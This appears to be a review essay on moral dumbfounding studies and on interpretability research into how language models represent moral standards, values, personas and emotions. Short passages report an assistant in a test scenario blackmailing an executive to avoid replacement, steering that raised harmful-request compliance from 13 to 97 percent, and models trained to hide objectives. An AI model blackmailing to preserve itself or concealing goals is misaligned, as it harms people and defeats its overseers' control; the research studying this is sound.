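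Even if that is what happened, it doesn't show that anyone followed a standard they couldn't state. Cushman and colleagues point out that the verdict requires no principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and a sister to have intercourse," which every student could have stated. The students lacked a justification for that principle. As the regress argument suggests, everyone eventually runs out of reasons, so being unable to defend a standard is different from being unable to state it.

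The students may not have lacked reasons either. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

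Royzman and colleagues then ran an interview much like Haidt's with 28 other students. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their verdict, and 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still believed that the siblings or people close to them would suffer. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to withdraw them or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done. Seven of the ten who had said that incest breaks a moral norm, a reason that doesn't depend on harm, also later said they had no strong reason.

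A third study estimated how common real dumbfounding is. Among 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them still called the act wrong. In interviews, one changed her verdict, another gave up the general view about harm, and a third said he had only meant to report the prevailing norm. The fourth saw the inconsistency and kept both views.

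McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that a person can agree with a reason without basing their judgment on it. They therefore excluded people from the count of dumbfounded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and raised it themselves, and in a second study they also checked whether people applied their harm-based reasons consistently in other situations. Few did, and both studies found evidence of dumbfounding. They also object that Royzman's interviewers pressed the last four students to be consistent, the sort of influence that Royzman and colleagues blame for Haidt's results. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, repeated the interviews and found that 17 percent of responses were admissions of having no reason. In two computer-based versions, the rates were 20 and 16 percent.

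Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than Haidt's figures suggest. Royzman and colleagues showed that a persistent interviewer can make people disown reasons they still hold, but McHugh and colleagues are right that those reasons might have played no part in the verdict. Uhlmann and Zhu also found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying their opinion of a person who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying their condemnation of the act. Some apparently unexplained verdicts on acts may therefore rest on a standard for people's characters.

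A single genuine case would show that someone can hold a normative belief without a reason for it. The man who kept both views is the best candidate in these studies. It would be strange to deny that he thought the siblings had done wrong, but this verdict didn't follow from the standard he could state, that such acts are wrong only if they harm someone.

### Where people's explanations come from

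In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed an account of where people get reasons that didn't produce their verdicts. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

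Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own conduct largely as they would explain anyone else's, by asking what would plausibly lead someone to act that way. In another study that supports this, they gave readers a disturbing scene from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages had no measurable effect on how moving people found the scene. Readers who had seen the passages tended to say that the passages had made the scene more moving, and readers who hadn't seen them predicted a similar effect, so the first group seemed to know no more about their own reactions than the second group could guess.

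The argument has a gap, because people can reach the same answer in different ways. A woman who chooses a coat because it is warm will give the reason an onlooker would guess, but she may know it from having thought about the cold. The readers also could not easily compare versions of the scene, since each had read only one. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), replied more generally that the accuracy of a report depends on what a person paid attention to and when she is asked. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report many of the steps they take. The shoppers may never have paid attention to the position of the stockings, and asking for their reasons afterwards invited them to guess.

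This reply shows that people sometimes know why they did something, but it gives less support to the moral justifications. Cushman and colleagues let subjects see both stories at once, so they could make the comparison that the readers couldn't. But the researchers asked for reasons only after subjects had given their ratings. The view that killing is worse than letting die is familiar from debates about euthanasia, and someone could use it to explain his own ratings without remembering how he reached them. The 81 percent who explained the action pairs may therefore have had a correct theory about people in general. Researchers could test this by asking people who hadn't made the ratings to explain them. If these people did equally well, the subjects' success would not be evidence that they had special access to their own standards. The same problem arises when a language model describes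 its values correctly.

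## What language models encode about the standard behind a verdict

Moral psychologists have to infer from a subject's ratings whether she has a principle about side effects. With an open-weight language model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, researchers can read and change every hidden state. They can find the parts of the model that produce a verdict and test whether the verdict depends on information about the standard.

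Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven are base models, trained only to predict text, and seven are versions trained further to follow instructions. The models use much the same parts to judge cruelty, bad manners and bad gardening. They also encode which kind of standard a case falls under, but removing that information barely changes the verdict. However, encoding that a matter is moral is different from having a criterion for deciding it. This is the main reason the experiments don't show that a model's verdicts hardly depend on the standard it represents.

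### 227 pairs of phrases

If a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified", a component that affects the answer may be responding specifically to the moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, where one phrase is better than the other by a particular standard.

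| Standard | Example (better / worse) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudential | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
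| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing each pair's intended category. They chose the better version, said whether the pair involved a judgment of anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference depended on each standard. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. Among the remaining pairs, the average moral rating was 2.8 for moral pairs and 0.2 for pairs about other norms. The annotators agreed almost completely about which version was better (0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less about which standard made it better (0.738).

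The researchers then gave the models each phrase followed by "is" or "is morally". Two sentences earlier in the prompt, about a sunny day and a flat tire, set the pattern of calling things good or bad. The researchers scored each phrase by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. A model's preference on a pair is the difference between its scores for the two versions. If comforting scores 0.5 and mocking scores −0.3, for example, the preference is 0.8.

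### Copying one attention head at a time

An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, has 512 of them. Activation patching tests them one by one. The researcher runs the model on the comforting phrase and saves what each head outputs. She then runs it on the mocking phrase, but replaces one head's output with the saved version and leaves the other heads in place. If the score moves toward approval, that head carries some of the difference between the verdicts. The effect of head h on pair i is

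e(i, h) = score of the worse version with h copied − score of the worse version.

Raw effects can mislead. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 heads had significantly larger effects on an early set of moral pairs than on control pairs about things like the weather. It would be absurd to call them all moral heads. Effects were larger across nearly the whole model, and that general difference disappeared in a pilot test where the comparison pairs concerned other norms and also ended in "is morally". Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

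share(i, h) = |e(i, h)| / sum of |e(i, k)| over all heads k.

In each model, the researchers took the ten heads that had looked most specifically moral on the early pairs and measured their combined share on the new ones. They then divided the share on moral pairs by the share on pairs about other norms. Averaged over the 14 models, this ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Both 97.5 percent confidence intervals (0.92 to 1.07 and 0.84 to 0.96) fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as no meaningful difference. So the heads they had picked for looking moral contribute about as much to judgments about other norms, such as how to cut a hedge, as they do to moral judgments.

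The models' preferences also depend partly on these ten heads. When the wording included "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23 percent of the preference on moral pairs and 28 percent on pairs about other norms. Without the word, it removed 18 and 21 percent. On 400 sentences from the ETHICS benchmark, the same replacement removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. The result was weaker when a model had to choose between the two versions of a pair, labeled A and B. In that test, the ten original heads had a larger effect than every random set in only six or seven of the models. These heads may have more to do with calling acts good or bad than with choosing between them.

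Even "normative" may be too narrow a name for what these heads do. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about non-moral norms, although nobody does wrong by losing a raffle. This difference is essential on Gibbard's account, because judging an act morally wrong means accepting norms for guilt and anger. The score doesn't capture the difference, since both "wrong" and "bad" count as disapproving words. Perhaps a moral verdict in these models combines a general evaluation with information about the kind of matter being judged, much as the derived model builds human verdicts out of non-moral judgments of cause and intention. The information about the category would then help make the verdict moral, even if it hardly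 changed how bad the act seemed.

### Reading the category

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models could name the category by ending each prompt with "is a matter of" and comparing the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". With five example sentences before each prompt, the annotators' standard had the highest probability of the five for 81 to 92 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Guessing would give 20 percent. Without the examples, the figure fell to between 54 and 76 percent. Even with the examples, the category words together received at most 13 percent of the probability, so the test measured which of the five labels the models ranked highest more than what they would usually write.

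The models can therefore produce the category on request. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to find out whether the models also encode it when the prompt only calls for "good" or "bad". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A hidden state in a middle layer is hard to read because later layers will still change it. The lens estimates what they would make of it on average. Suppose a researcher nudges one number in the hidden state and measures how each number in the final layer responds. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts:

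**J** = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**.

They then used the average in place of the remaining layers:

lens(**h**) = softmax(W · norm(**Jh**)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final hidden state into a score for each token. The result ranks the words that the hidden state being examined tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't learn from labeled examples, so a good result can't come from fitting quirks of the moral pairs.

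For the toy judge, the Jacobian of the score is (3, 1), the two weights of its operative standard. The Jacobian lens instead uses rates of change to translate a hidden state into words. In its basic form it reads only single tokens, so it could show "morality" or "harm", but no single token means "harm counts three times as much as deceit".

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. If raising some number by 1 adds 6 to the score in half of all contexts and nothing in the other half, the average effect of 3 is wrong in every context. The readings are clearest in the middle of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers.

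Liga and colleagues fitted the lens to their eight models of up to 3 billion parameters and read the last token of prompts ending in plain "is". At the best layer, the lens gave the moral words a higher probability for a random moral phrase than for a random phrase about another norm 95 to 99 percent of the time. In the Llama and Qwen models, the likeliest of the five labels matched the annotators' standard in 77 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 31 to 67 percent at the output. The models encode the category even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and in the Llama and Qwen models it is easier to read before the output.

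The lens also gives a direction for the moral words. Researchers can remove this direction from a hidden state or swap it for the direction of another standard, such as safety. The table compares the effect of these changes with those of other interventions.

| Change to the model | Fall in preference, moral pairs | Fall in preference, other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten shared heads replaced by their average, without "morally" (median of 14 models) | 18% | 21% |
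| Direction of the answer words reversed (Llama-3.2-1B, with "morally") | 112% | 104% |
| Direction of the moral words removed or exchanged, without "morally" (seven of eight models) | 2 to 11% | About half as much, or none |
| A few hundred neurons that respond differently to moral pairs replaced by their average, without "morally" (four Llama models) | 5 to 9% | 2% or less |

A fall of more than 100 percent means the model came to prefer the worse version. Removing the moral direction had no comparable effect. When the prompt included "morally", removing that direction selectively lowered the moral preference in only one of the eight models, perhaps because the word already supplies the category.

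### What the small effect leaves open

Suppose the toy judge also has a tag that is set to "moral" whenever harm or deceit is above 0. Deleting the tag changes no verdict, because the formula doesn't use it. The same is true in the version of the toy that looks up its weights in a stored table, even though every verdict in that version depends on a represented standard. The small effect of the moral direction is compatible with either version. It shows that the verdict hardly depends on the label "moral", which isn't a criterion for telling right from wrong.

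The moral pairs differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. A standard would give weight to these considerations, and a model could use them without classifying the case as moral. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, propose testing whether the features that carry ethically relevant information cause the verdict. Even medical or legal features would count if they carry the relevant facts. Passing the test would show that a model uses the right inputs. To recover its standard, a researcher would also have to measure how much each input changes the verdict.

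Another difficulty is that the standards mostly agree about these cases. Mocking a crying child is both cruel and bad manners, so a model that switched from the moral standard to etiquette should still give a negative verdict. A more informative experiment would use acts that are good by one standard and bad by another, such as a polite lie about a present. If replacing one standard's direction with the other's reversed the verdict on such acts, that would be strong evidence that the model was using the standard it represented.

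Removing one direction may also leave other copies of the information in place. A simple classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten shared heads in 83 percent of cases, but it did equally well on the output of ten random heads. Because the information is spread so widely, later layers may recover it from somewhere else. This makes it hard to meet Harding's requirement that a proper ablation should make every successful probe less certain.

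Even the small effect may be partly due to something other than the standard. Liga and colleagues wrote "twins", pairs that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequence. In one example, a driver leaves either a child's seatbelt unfastened, which is a moral matter, or their own, which is a prudential one. The neurons in the last row of the table affected both members of a twin about equally in most tests, so they seem to respond more to the situation than to the standard. The same could be true of the lens direction. The researchers also tried adding a different category direction, computed by subtracting the average hidden state for other norms from the average for moral phrases, and it lowered the evaluation of every kind of pair. Much of that direction may have reflected the grim tone of moral subject matter.

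The preference was larger for the moral member of the twins in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none. In those 11, the model weighted a harm to others more heavily than the same harm to oneself. This weighting is a small part of an operative standard. The researchers could see it in the verdicts, but the heads and neurons they had identified reflected it weakly if at all. It may exist only in the model's dispositions, as it does in the original toy, or it may be encoded in a part that nobody has identified yet.

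All the results about category are exploratory. Liga and colleagues fixed their main hypotheses about the heads before running any model on the new pairs. They designed the later analyses after that, though they wrote down how they would interpret the possible outcomes before running these analyses. The lens results come only from the smallest models, which are far smaller than current commercial models.

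It is also unclear whose verdict these experiments measure. Someone who knows Victorian sermons could finish the sentence "Dancing on a Sunday is" with "wicked" and see nothing wrong with dancing. A model that completes raw text may likewise be predicting what a typical writer would say. The instruction-trained models received the same raw text, without the format of a conversation with an assistant. Their heads had much the same roles as those in the base models, which fits the idea that the shared machinery is used for text in general. But Gurnee and colleagues report that further training makes the contents of the lens reflect the assistant's point of view, so that reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear while the model is still reading a user's message. A model might therefore use a standard in conversation that it doesn't use when completing raw text.

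Represented principles mattered more in another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behavior improved even when no one interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing those representations largely undid the improvement. Because the researchers had trained this model for the purpose, the result doesn't show that ordinary verdicts depend on such words, but it is evidence against any general claim that verdicts can't depend on them.

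Finally, completing "is a matter of" correctly requires a model to classify an act, not to describe itself. Liga and colleagues did not test self-descriptions, so their study can't show whether a model's account of its values would match its verdicts. They also didn't test for abstract values, which other researchers have tried to detect with probes.

### Moral foundations

Finer categories would come closer to a criterion. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns named by Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that morality has several distinct bases. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a set about breaches of mere social convention. A foundation's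 direction is the average hidden state for its scenarios minus the average for a comparison set.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated moral posts from a baseline of social norms, though in some a moral post outscored a baseline post in only a little more than 55 percent of comparisons. Base models already have these directions, so the directions come from learning to predict text. Further training changed their strength, but not always in the same way. It strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

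Steering along a direction also changed how the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, answers about that foundation shifted steadily more as the steering got stronger. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions control moral behavior. But the questionnaire consists mostly of rating general statements about morality, so the experiment tells us more about the standards models state than about their verdicts on cases.

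Steering also can't easily distinguish a change of standard from a change in how the case looks to the system. If someone adds 0.5 to the harm score of every act, the toy judge will condemn more acts even though its weight on harm is still 3, and an onlooker might mistakenly say that it now cares more about harm. Steering a language model along the care direction could similarly make every statement seem to the model to involve suffering.

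For the same reason, the results give only weak support to Yu and colleagues' view that morality has several irreducible parts. People use different words to write about disloyalty and about cruelty, so a model that learned to predict both kinds of text would need to distinguish them even if every human moral judgment were ultimately based on harm.

### Rules and consequences

Two people can agree that a case involves care and still judge it differently, because one asks which rule applies and the other asks who will get hurt. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tests whether models encode this difference separately from the verdict. In the main data, each moral scenario comes with a question that mentions either a rule or outcomes, and the correct answer is "acceptable" half the time in each group. Because of this balance, a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of question need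 not also distinguish the answers.

In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction for the framing and another for the answer. Each direction had a correlation above 0.85 with its own factor and close to zero with the other on the training examples. Probes for both factors were always right on test questions that used the same templates.

The framing probe did much worse on new wording. It classified 19 of 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand correctly, while a simple search for telltale words classified 24 correctly. The probe did beat two classifiers that had learned word patterns from the training questions, which scored at chance or below. Still, most of its success on the original test could come from recognizing phrases such as "given the social rule". The direction also failed to predict whether a model would reason from rules or consequences when the question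 mentioned neither. And since the prompt states the rule, the model is encoding a standard it has just been given. Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to the style of moral reasoning in a question.

Removing the framing direction had almost no selective effect on the answers. Adding it shifted them more than twice as much as adding random vectors did, and pushed all four groups of questions toward "acceptable". Shi also wrote ten scenarios in which rules and consequences support opposite answers, a kind of test that the study of minimal pairs lacked. Steering raised accuracy from four to seven out of ten when the question mentioned the rule, and left it at eight out of ten when the question mentioned the consequences. Shi reads this asymmetry as evidence against a general push toward acceptance, but the evidence is weak with ten questions in each group. Shi also notes that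 the model may have been too confident about the consequence questions for any push to change its answers.

All three studies found that models hold readable information about what kind of moral matter a text concerns. Liga and colleagues and Shi both found that removing this information changes the verdict little. Yu and colleagues found directions specific to moral content, while Liga and colleagues found no heads specific to moral verdicts. These findings are compatible because the same heads can handle different contents. The large effects of steering are also compatible with the small effects of removal, because adding a direction can change an output that doesn't normally depend on it. Adding Liga and colleagues' moral category direction made the models judge everything more harshly, and adding Shi's framing direction made them judge everything more leniently, but neither made a model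 judge by a different standard.

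## Probes for values a model holds and values it describes

A language model predicting the next page of a novel about a con man has to keep track of which of his statements are lies, so it needs to encode honesty whether or not its own answers are honest. A probe that detects honesty in the model's hidden states may have found only the model's understanding of honesty. Researchers have to rule that out before calling the result one of the model's own values.

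### Four tests

If developers trained one copy of a model to give users frank opinions and another to flatter them, both copies would still understand stories about liars. A probe trained on such stories might therefore work equally well on either copy. A probe for the frank copy's own honesty would have to detect something other than this understanding.

First, to show that a model holds a value, the direction a probe finds must affect the model's choices. If a user shows the frank copy a bad poem, weakening the direction should make the reply less frank. Reading the value with a probe isn't enough, because a probe can read deceit from the toy judge even if deceit has a weight of 0.

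A second test is whether the direction is active when nobody mentions the value. The user with the poem never mentions honesty, and a frank reply doesn't have to either, so a direction that is active only in text that discusses honesty can't be what makes the reply frank. Stories that portray honesty without naming it are an intermediate case, because they are still about honesty.

The third test is whether the direction tracks the model's own stance. "Honesty is for fools" and "honesty comes first" are both about honesty, but they take opposite stances on it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) labels topic and stance separately. One language model identifies which values a text involves, and another then scores each value +1 if the text endorses acting on it, −1 if it discourages this, and 0 if it is neutral. Two human annotators who applied the same labels agreed well (0.81,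 where 1 is perfect agreement). The test also requires identifying whose stance is being expressed, because a user and the assistant may hold different ones.

Finally, the direction's reading, or the effect of changing it, should differ between models that behave differently. A learned value may hardly vary within one model, which gives a probe little to learn from, but it does vary between the frank copy and the flattering one. If the honesty reading just before the reply to the poem is the same in both, and changing it has the same effect, it can't explain why only one is frank. This comparison works best between versions of the same model, since a direction in one model's hidden states may mean nothing in another's. Models that researchers have trained to hide an objective would also be useful, because the researchers know what the probe should find.

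The first test resembles the use condition in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The paper's accuracy and coherence conditions help less here, because the flattering copy can be accurate and coherent about honesty in novels. A failed test is stronger evidence against the probe than against the model holding the value, because the frank copy's honesty might come from a pattern spread over many components, in which case no single direction would pass.

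### Ten values in six models

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including patriotism, equality, courage and rest, in six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 by how much it brought the value to mind. In one example, the word "patriotism" got a 6. The probes learned to predict these scores from the models' internal activity.

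In all six models, concrete stories about a value also activated the probe for that value more strongly than the probes for other values. One story about curiosity never uses the word, but describes children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The result was the same for a third kind of text, which Zhang and colleagues describe as reasoning about decisions. However, the prompt they list for producing this text asks the model to analyze a story "only from the perspective of human-value." A model that follows this instruction is discussing values rather than making a decision that depends on them.

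This transfer is good evidence that the models connect an abstract idea with its instances. They would need that connection to summarize the story about the diary, whatever their own values were. Zhang and colleagues also found that the probes agreed with ratings by three commercial models, but those models had answered the same question about what a text brings to mind, so their agreement confirms only that the probes detect the text's topic.

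Steering the models by adding a probe's direction changed whether they judged a concrete story to be related to the value, and which of two actions they chose in a dilemma. It had no significant effect on whether they judged an abstract passage to be related to the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model, while concrete judgments can be influenced.

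The asymmetry may well come from the choice of test items. The abstract passages were either about the value or unrelated to it, so the models were nearly certain about most of them. The average of about 50 percent "related" for these passages combined answers near 100 percent with answers near 0. For the concrete tests, Zhang and colleagues removed items on which a model was already too certain, so an average of about 50 percent meant the model was undecided about many of the remaining items.

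A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Let z be the log-odds of answering "related", which gives the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose steering adds 1 to z for every text. An undecided story starts at z = 0, so its probability rises from 50 to 73 percent. Two abstract passages with z = 6 and z = −6 go from 99.8 to 99.9 percent and from 0.2 to 0.7 percent, so their average rises only from 50 to 50.3 percent. A plot of average probabilities would therefore show a large effect on stories and almost none on abstract passages, even though steering changed z by the same amount in both.

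Zhang and colleagues recognize that polarized items resist steering, and they note that the abstract passages may fall in a range where steering has no visible effect. A researcher could test the anchor hypothesis by comparing changes in log-odds, or by writing abstract passages as ambiguous as the stories. Without such a test, the result is weak evidence that models hold abstract values more firmly than they apply them.

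The effects of steering matter more for deciding whose values these are. In one story, a scientist persists with a ridiculed theory out of ego, and the text states that courage had nothing to do with it. The unsteered model answers no when asked whether the text is related to courage. With the courage direction added, it answers yes, citing the text's contrast between courage and ego. In another example, the unsteered model relates a failing power grid to rest because the text says that the grid isn't resting, and steering away from rest changes its answer to no. In both cases, steering changed what the model treated as relevant, which would be an odd effect for a direction that encoded approval of courage or rest.

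The dilemmas come closer to testing a value. In one, someone has promised to help a friend prepare for a job interview, but their boss wants them at a client meeting that could lead to a promotion. A Llama model chose the meeting, but after being steered toward integrity, it chose to keep the promise. This change is hard to interpret because the instructions for writing the dilemmas required one option to reflect the value being tested and the other to reflect something else. A direction that merely brought integrity to mind might therefore favor the option that involves a promise. Dilemmas in which both options involve integrity, such as admitting a mistake or covering it up, would be more informative.

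Probes for monitoring conversations have a similar problem. *Model vs. User* (2026) trains probes on datasets labeled with the ten basic values of Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which include benevolence, power and tradition. It then reads the probes at every turn to measure how the model's alignment with these values changes. On the labeled data, the probes ranked an item with a given value above one without it 82 to 84 percent of the time. This result measures how well the probes match the labels, which doesn't establish whether the model holds the values. If a user spends several turns praising tradition, the reading for tradition could rise because the model is representing the user's view, even if it has not adopted it.

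### Values expressed with and without instructions

One way to get closer to a model's own values is to use its own replies. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave models 26,334 questions that users had asked chatbots and collected replies under two conditions. In the intrinsic condition, the system prompt, which normally contains a developer's instructions, was empty. In the prompted condition, it contained an instruction to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers computed a direction for the value much as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations, by subtracting the average hidden state of replies that didn't express the value from the average for replies that did.

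The intrinsic and prompted directions for the same value overlap. Many of the same neurons contribute to both, and strengthening these shared neurons often increased expression of the value more than strengthening the others did. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with similar values side by side and conflicting values, such as benevolence and achievement, opposite each other. The parts that the intrinsic and prompted directions share roughly reproduce this circle, but the differences between the directions don't.

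To see what each direction adds, Han and colleagues removed its overlap with the other direction and steered the model with what remained. The table shows the average change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic without its overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
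| Prompted without its overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the overlap between the two directions removed, the prompted direction keeps most of its strength on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic direction loses most of its strength. In free-form answers, both keep about half. The prompted direction's advantage therefore seems to depend largely on the questionnaire's fixed answer format.

Han and colleagues found that much of what prompting adds is not specific to any one value. For each of ten values, they subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one, and the ten differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of attempts to make it answer harmful requests from 13 to 97 percent on one benchmark, so this shared component appears to promote obedience to instructions. It may come from how they built the prompted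 directions. When the system prompt demands a value, the replies that express the value are also the ones that comply with the prompt, so comparing them with the other replies also compares obedience with disobedience.

The intrinsic directions look better on the second test. Steering with them produced more varied language than steering with the prompted directions. The neurons specific to the intrinsic direction for achievement respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even in text that doesn't mention achievement. Neurons specific to prompted directions more often respond to obvious keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security.

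The questionnaire is weak evidence about choices, because steering changed only the model's report of how much it resembles a described person. But the directions also changed how the model resolved dilemmas between values. On a benchmark of text adventure games, where the model has to act and isn't asked about its values, steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering toward benevolence reduced both.

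"Intrinsic" is still a misleading name for these directions. The same model has one for each of the ten values, including pairs that conflict, so if having a direction meant holding the value, every model in the study would hold all ten. A reply may express achievement only because the user asked how to get promoted. To find out which values the model favors, a researcher would need to use requests that don't call for a particular value and compare how strongly each direction activates.

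### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced another method, persona vectors, which starts from character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used their procedure to map 240 traits. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging a trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under each prompt, and a judge model scores from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the average hidden state of the answers with the trait minus the average of those without it. Here both sets of answers follow an instruction, so the effect of obedience should mostly cancel out in the subtraction.

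*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism to measure and steer how Qwen 2.5-7B plays strategic games. *PERSONA* (2026) found that adding a trait's vector reliably increased the trait, with two exceptions. "Dependable" had little room to rise because the models were already dependable, and "self-interested" hardly increased even under strong steering. The models evidently have a vector for self-interest, but a researcher couldn't learn how little it affects their own tendency just by finding it.

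*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports the distinction between values a model holds and values it describes. It follows vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor through the pretraining of two open models, before they are trained as assistants. A vector for evil at that stage shows that the model can represent evil characters, who are common in fiction and history.

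Persona vectors also raise the question of whose stance the third test is about. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss which entity associated with a language model could have mental states, if any does. David Chalmers objects to choosing the model itself, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona tied to a single conversation, and a persona tied to the model more generally. They also think directions like persona vectors explain why training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can push it into a broadly "evil" persona, a finding that bears on the fourth test.

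Learned values are most naturally attributed to the default assistant, the persona that appears when no prompt asks for another. Training shapes that persona's tendencies, which persist across conversations. On this reading, a probe passes the third test if it tracks the assistant's stance even when the text contains a con man.

### Emotion probes that follow any character

Probes for emotions fail that requirement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. The direction for an emotion is the average hidden state for its stories minus the average over all emotions. An emotion isn't a value, but researchers could make a probe for honesty the same way, from stories about honest people.

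The emotion directions respond to any character. If a text says one person is calm and another is angry, the direction for calm becomes active again when the text returns to the first person. Sofroniew and colleagues also built directions from dialogues between a human and an AI assistant. They found one set for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. Neither set was specific to the assistant, since replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave almost the same directions. They can't rule out that the model also has assistant-specific directions, but they didn't find any.

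They also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else. When characters hid an emotion, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 in 76 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which testing only on similar held-out dialogues would not have revealed.

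Yet the character-neutral directions strongly affect what the assistant does. In one fictional scenario, the assistant learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model chose blackmail 22 percent of the time. Adding a little of the direction for "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and adding the direction for "calm" reduced it to 0. A direction can therefore pass the test of affecting choices without belonging to the model's own character, so the blackmail result does not show that the assistant is a desperate character.

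Where in the text researchers read the direction also matters. When a user cheerfully reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the direction for "terrified" is more active than it is for a safe dose, although the user isn't frightened. Readings taken just before the assistant replies predict the emotional tone of its answer better than readings taken at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). A researcher who wants to measure the assistant's stance should therefore read the hidden states just before the reply, even if the same direction would represent that emotion in any character.

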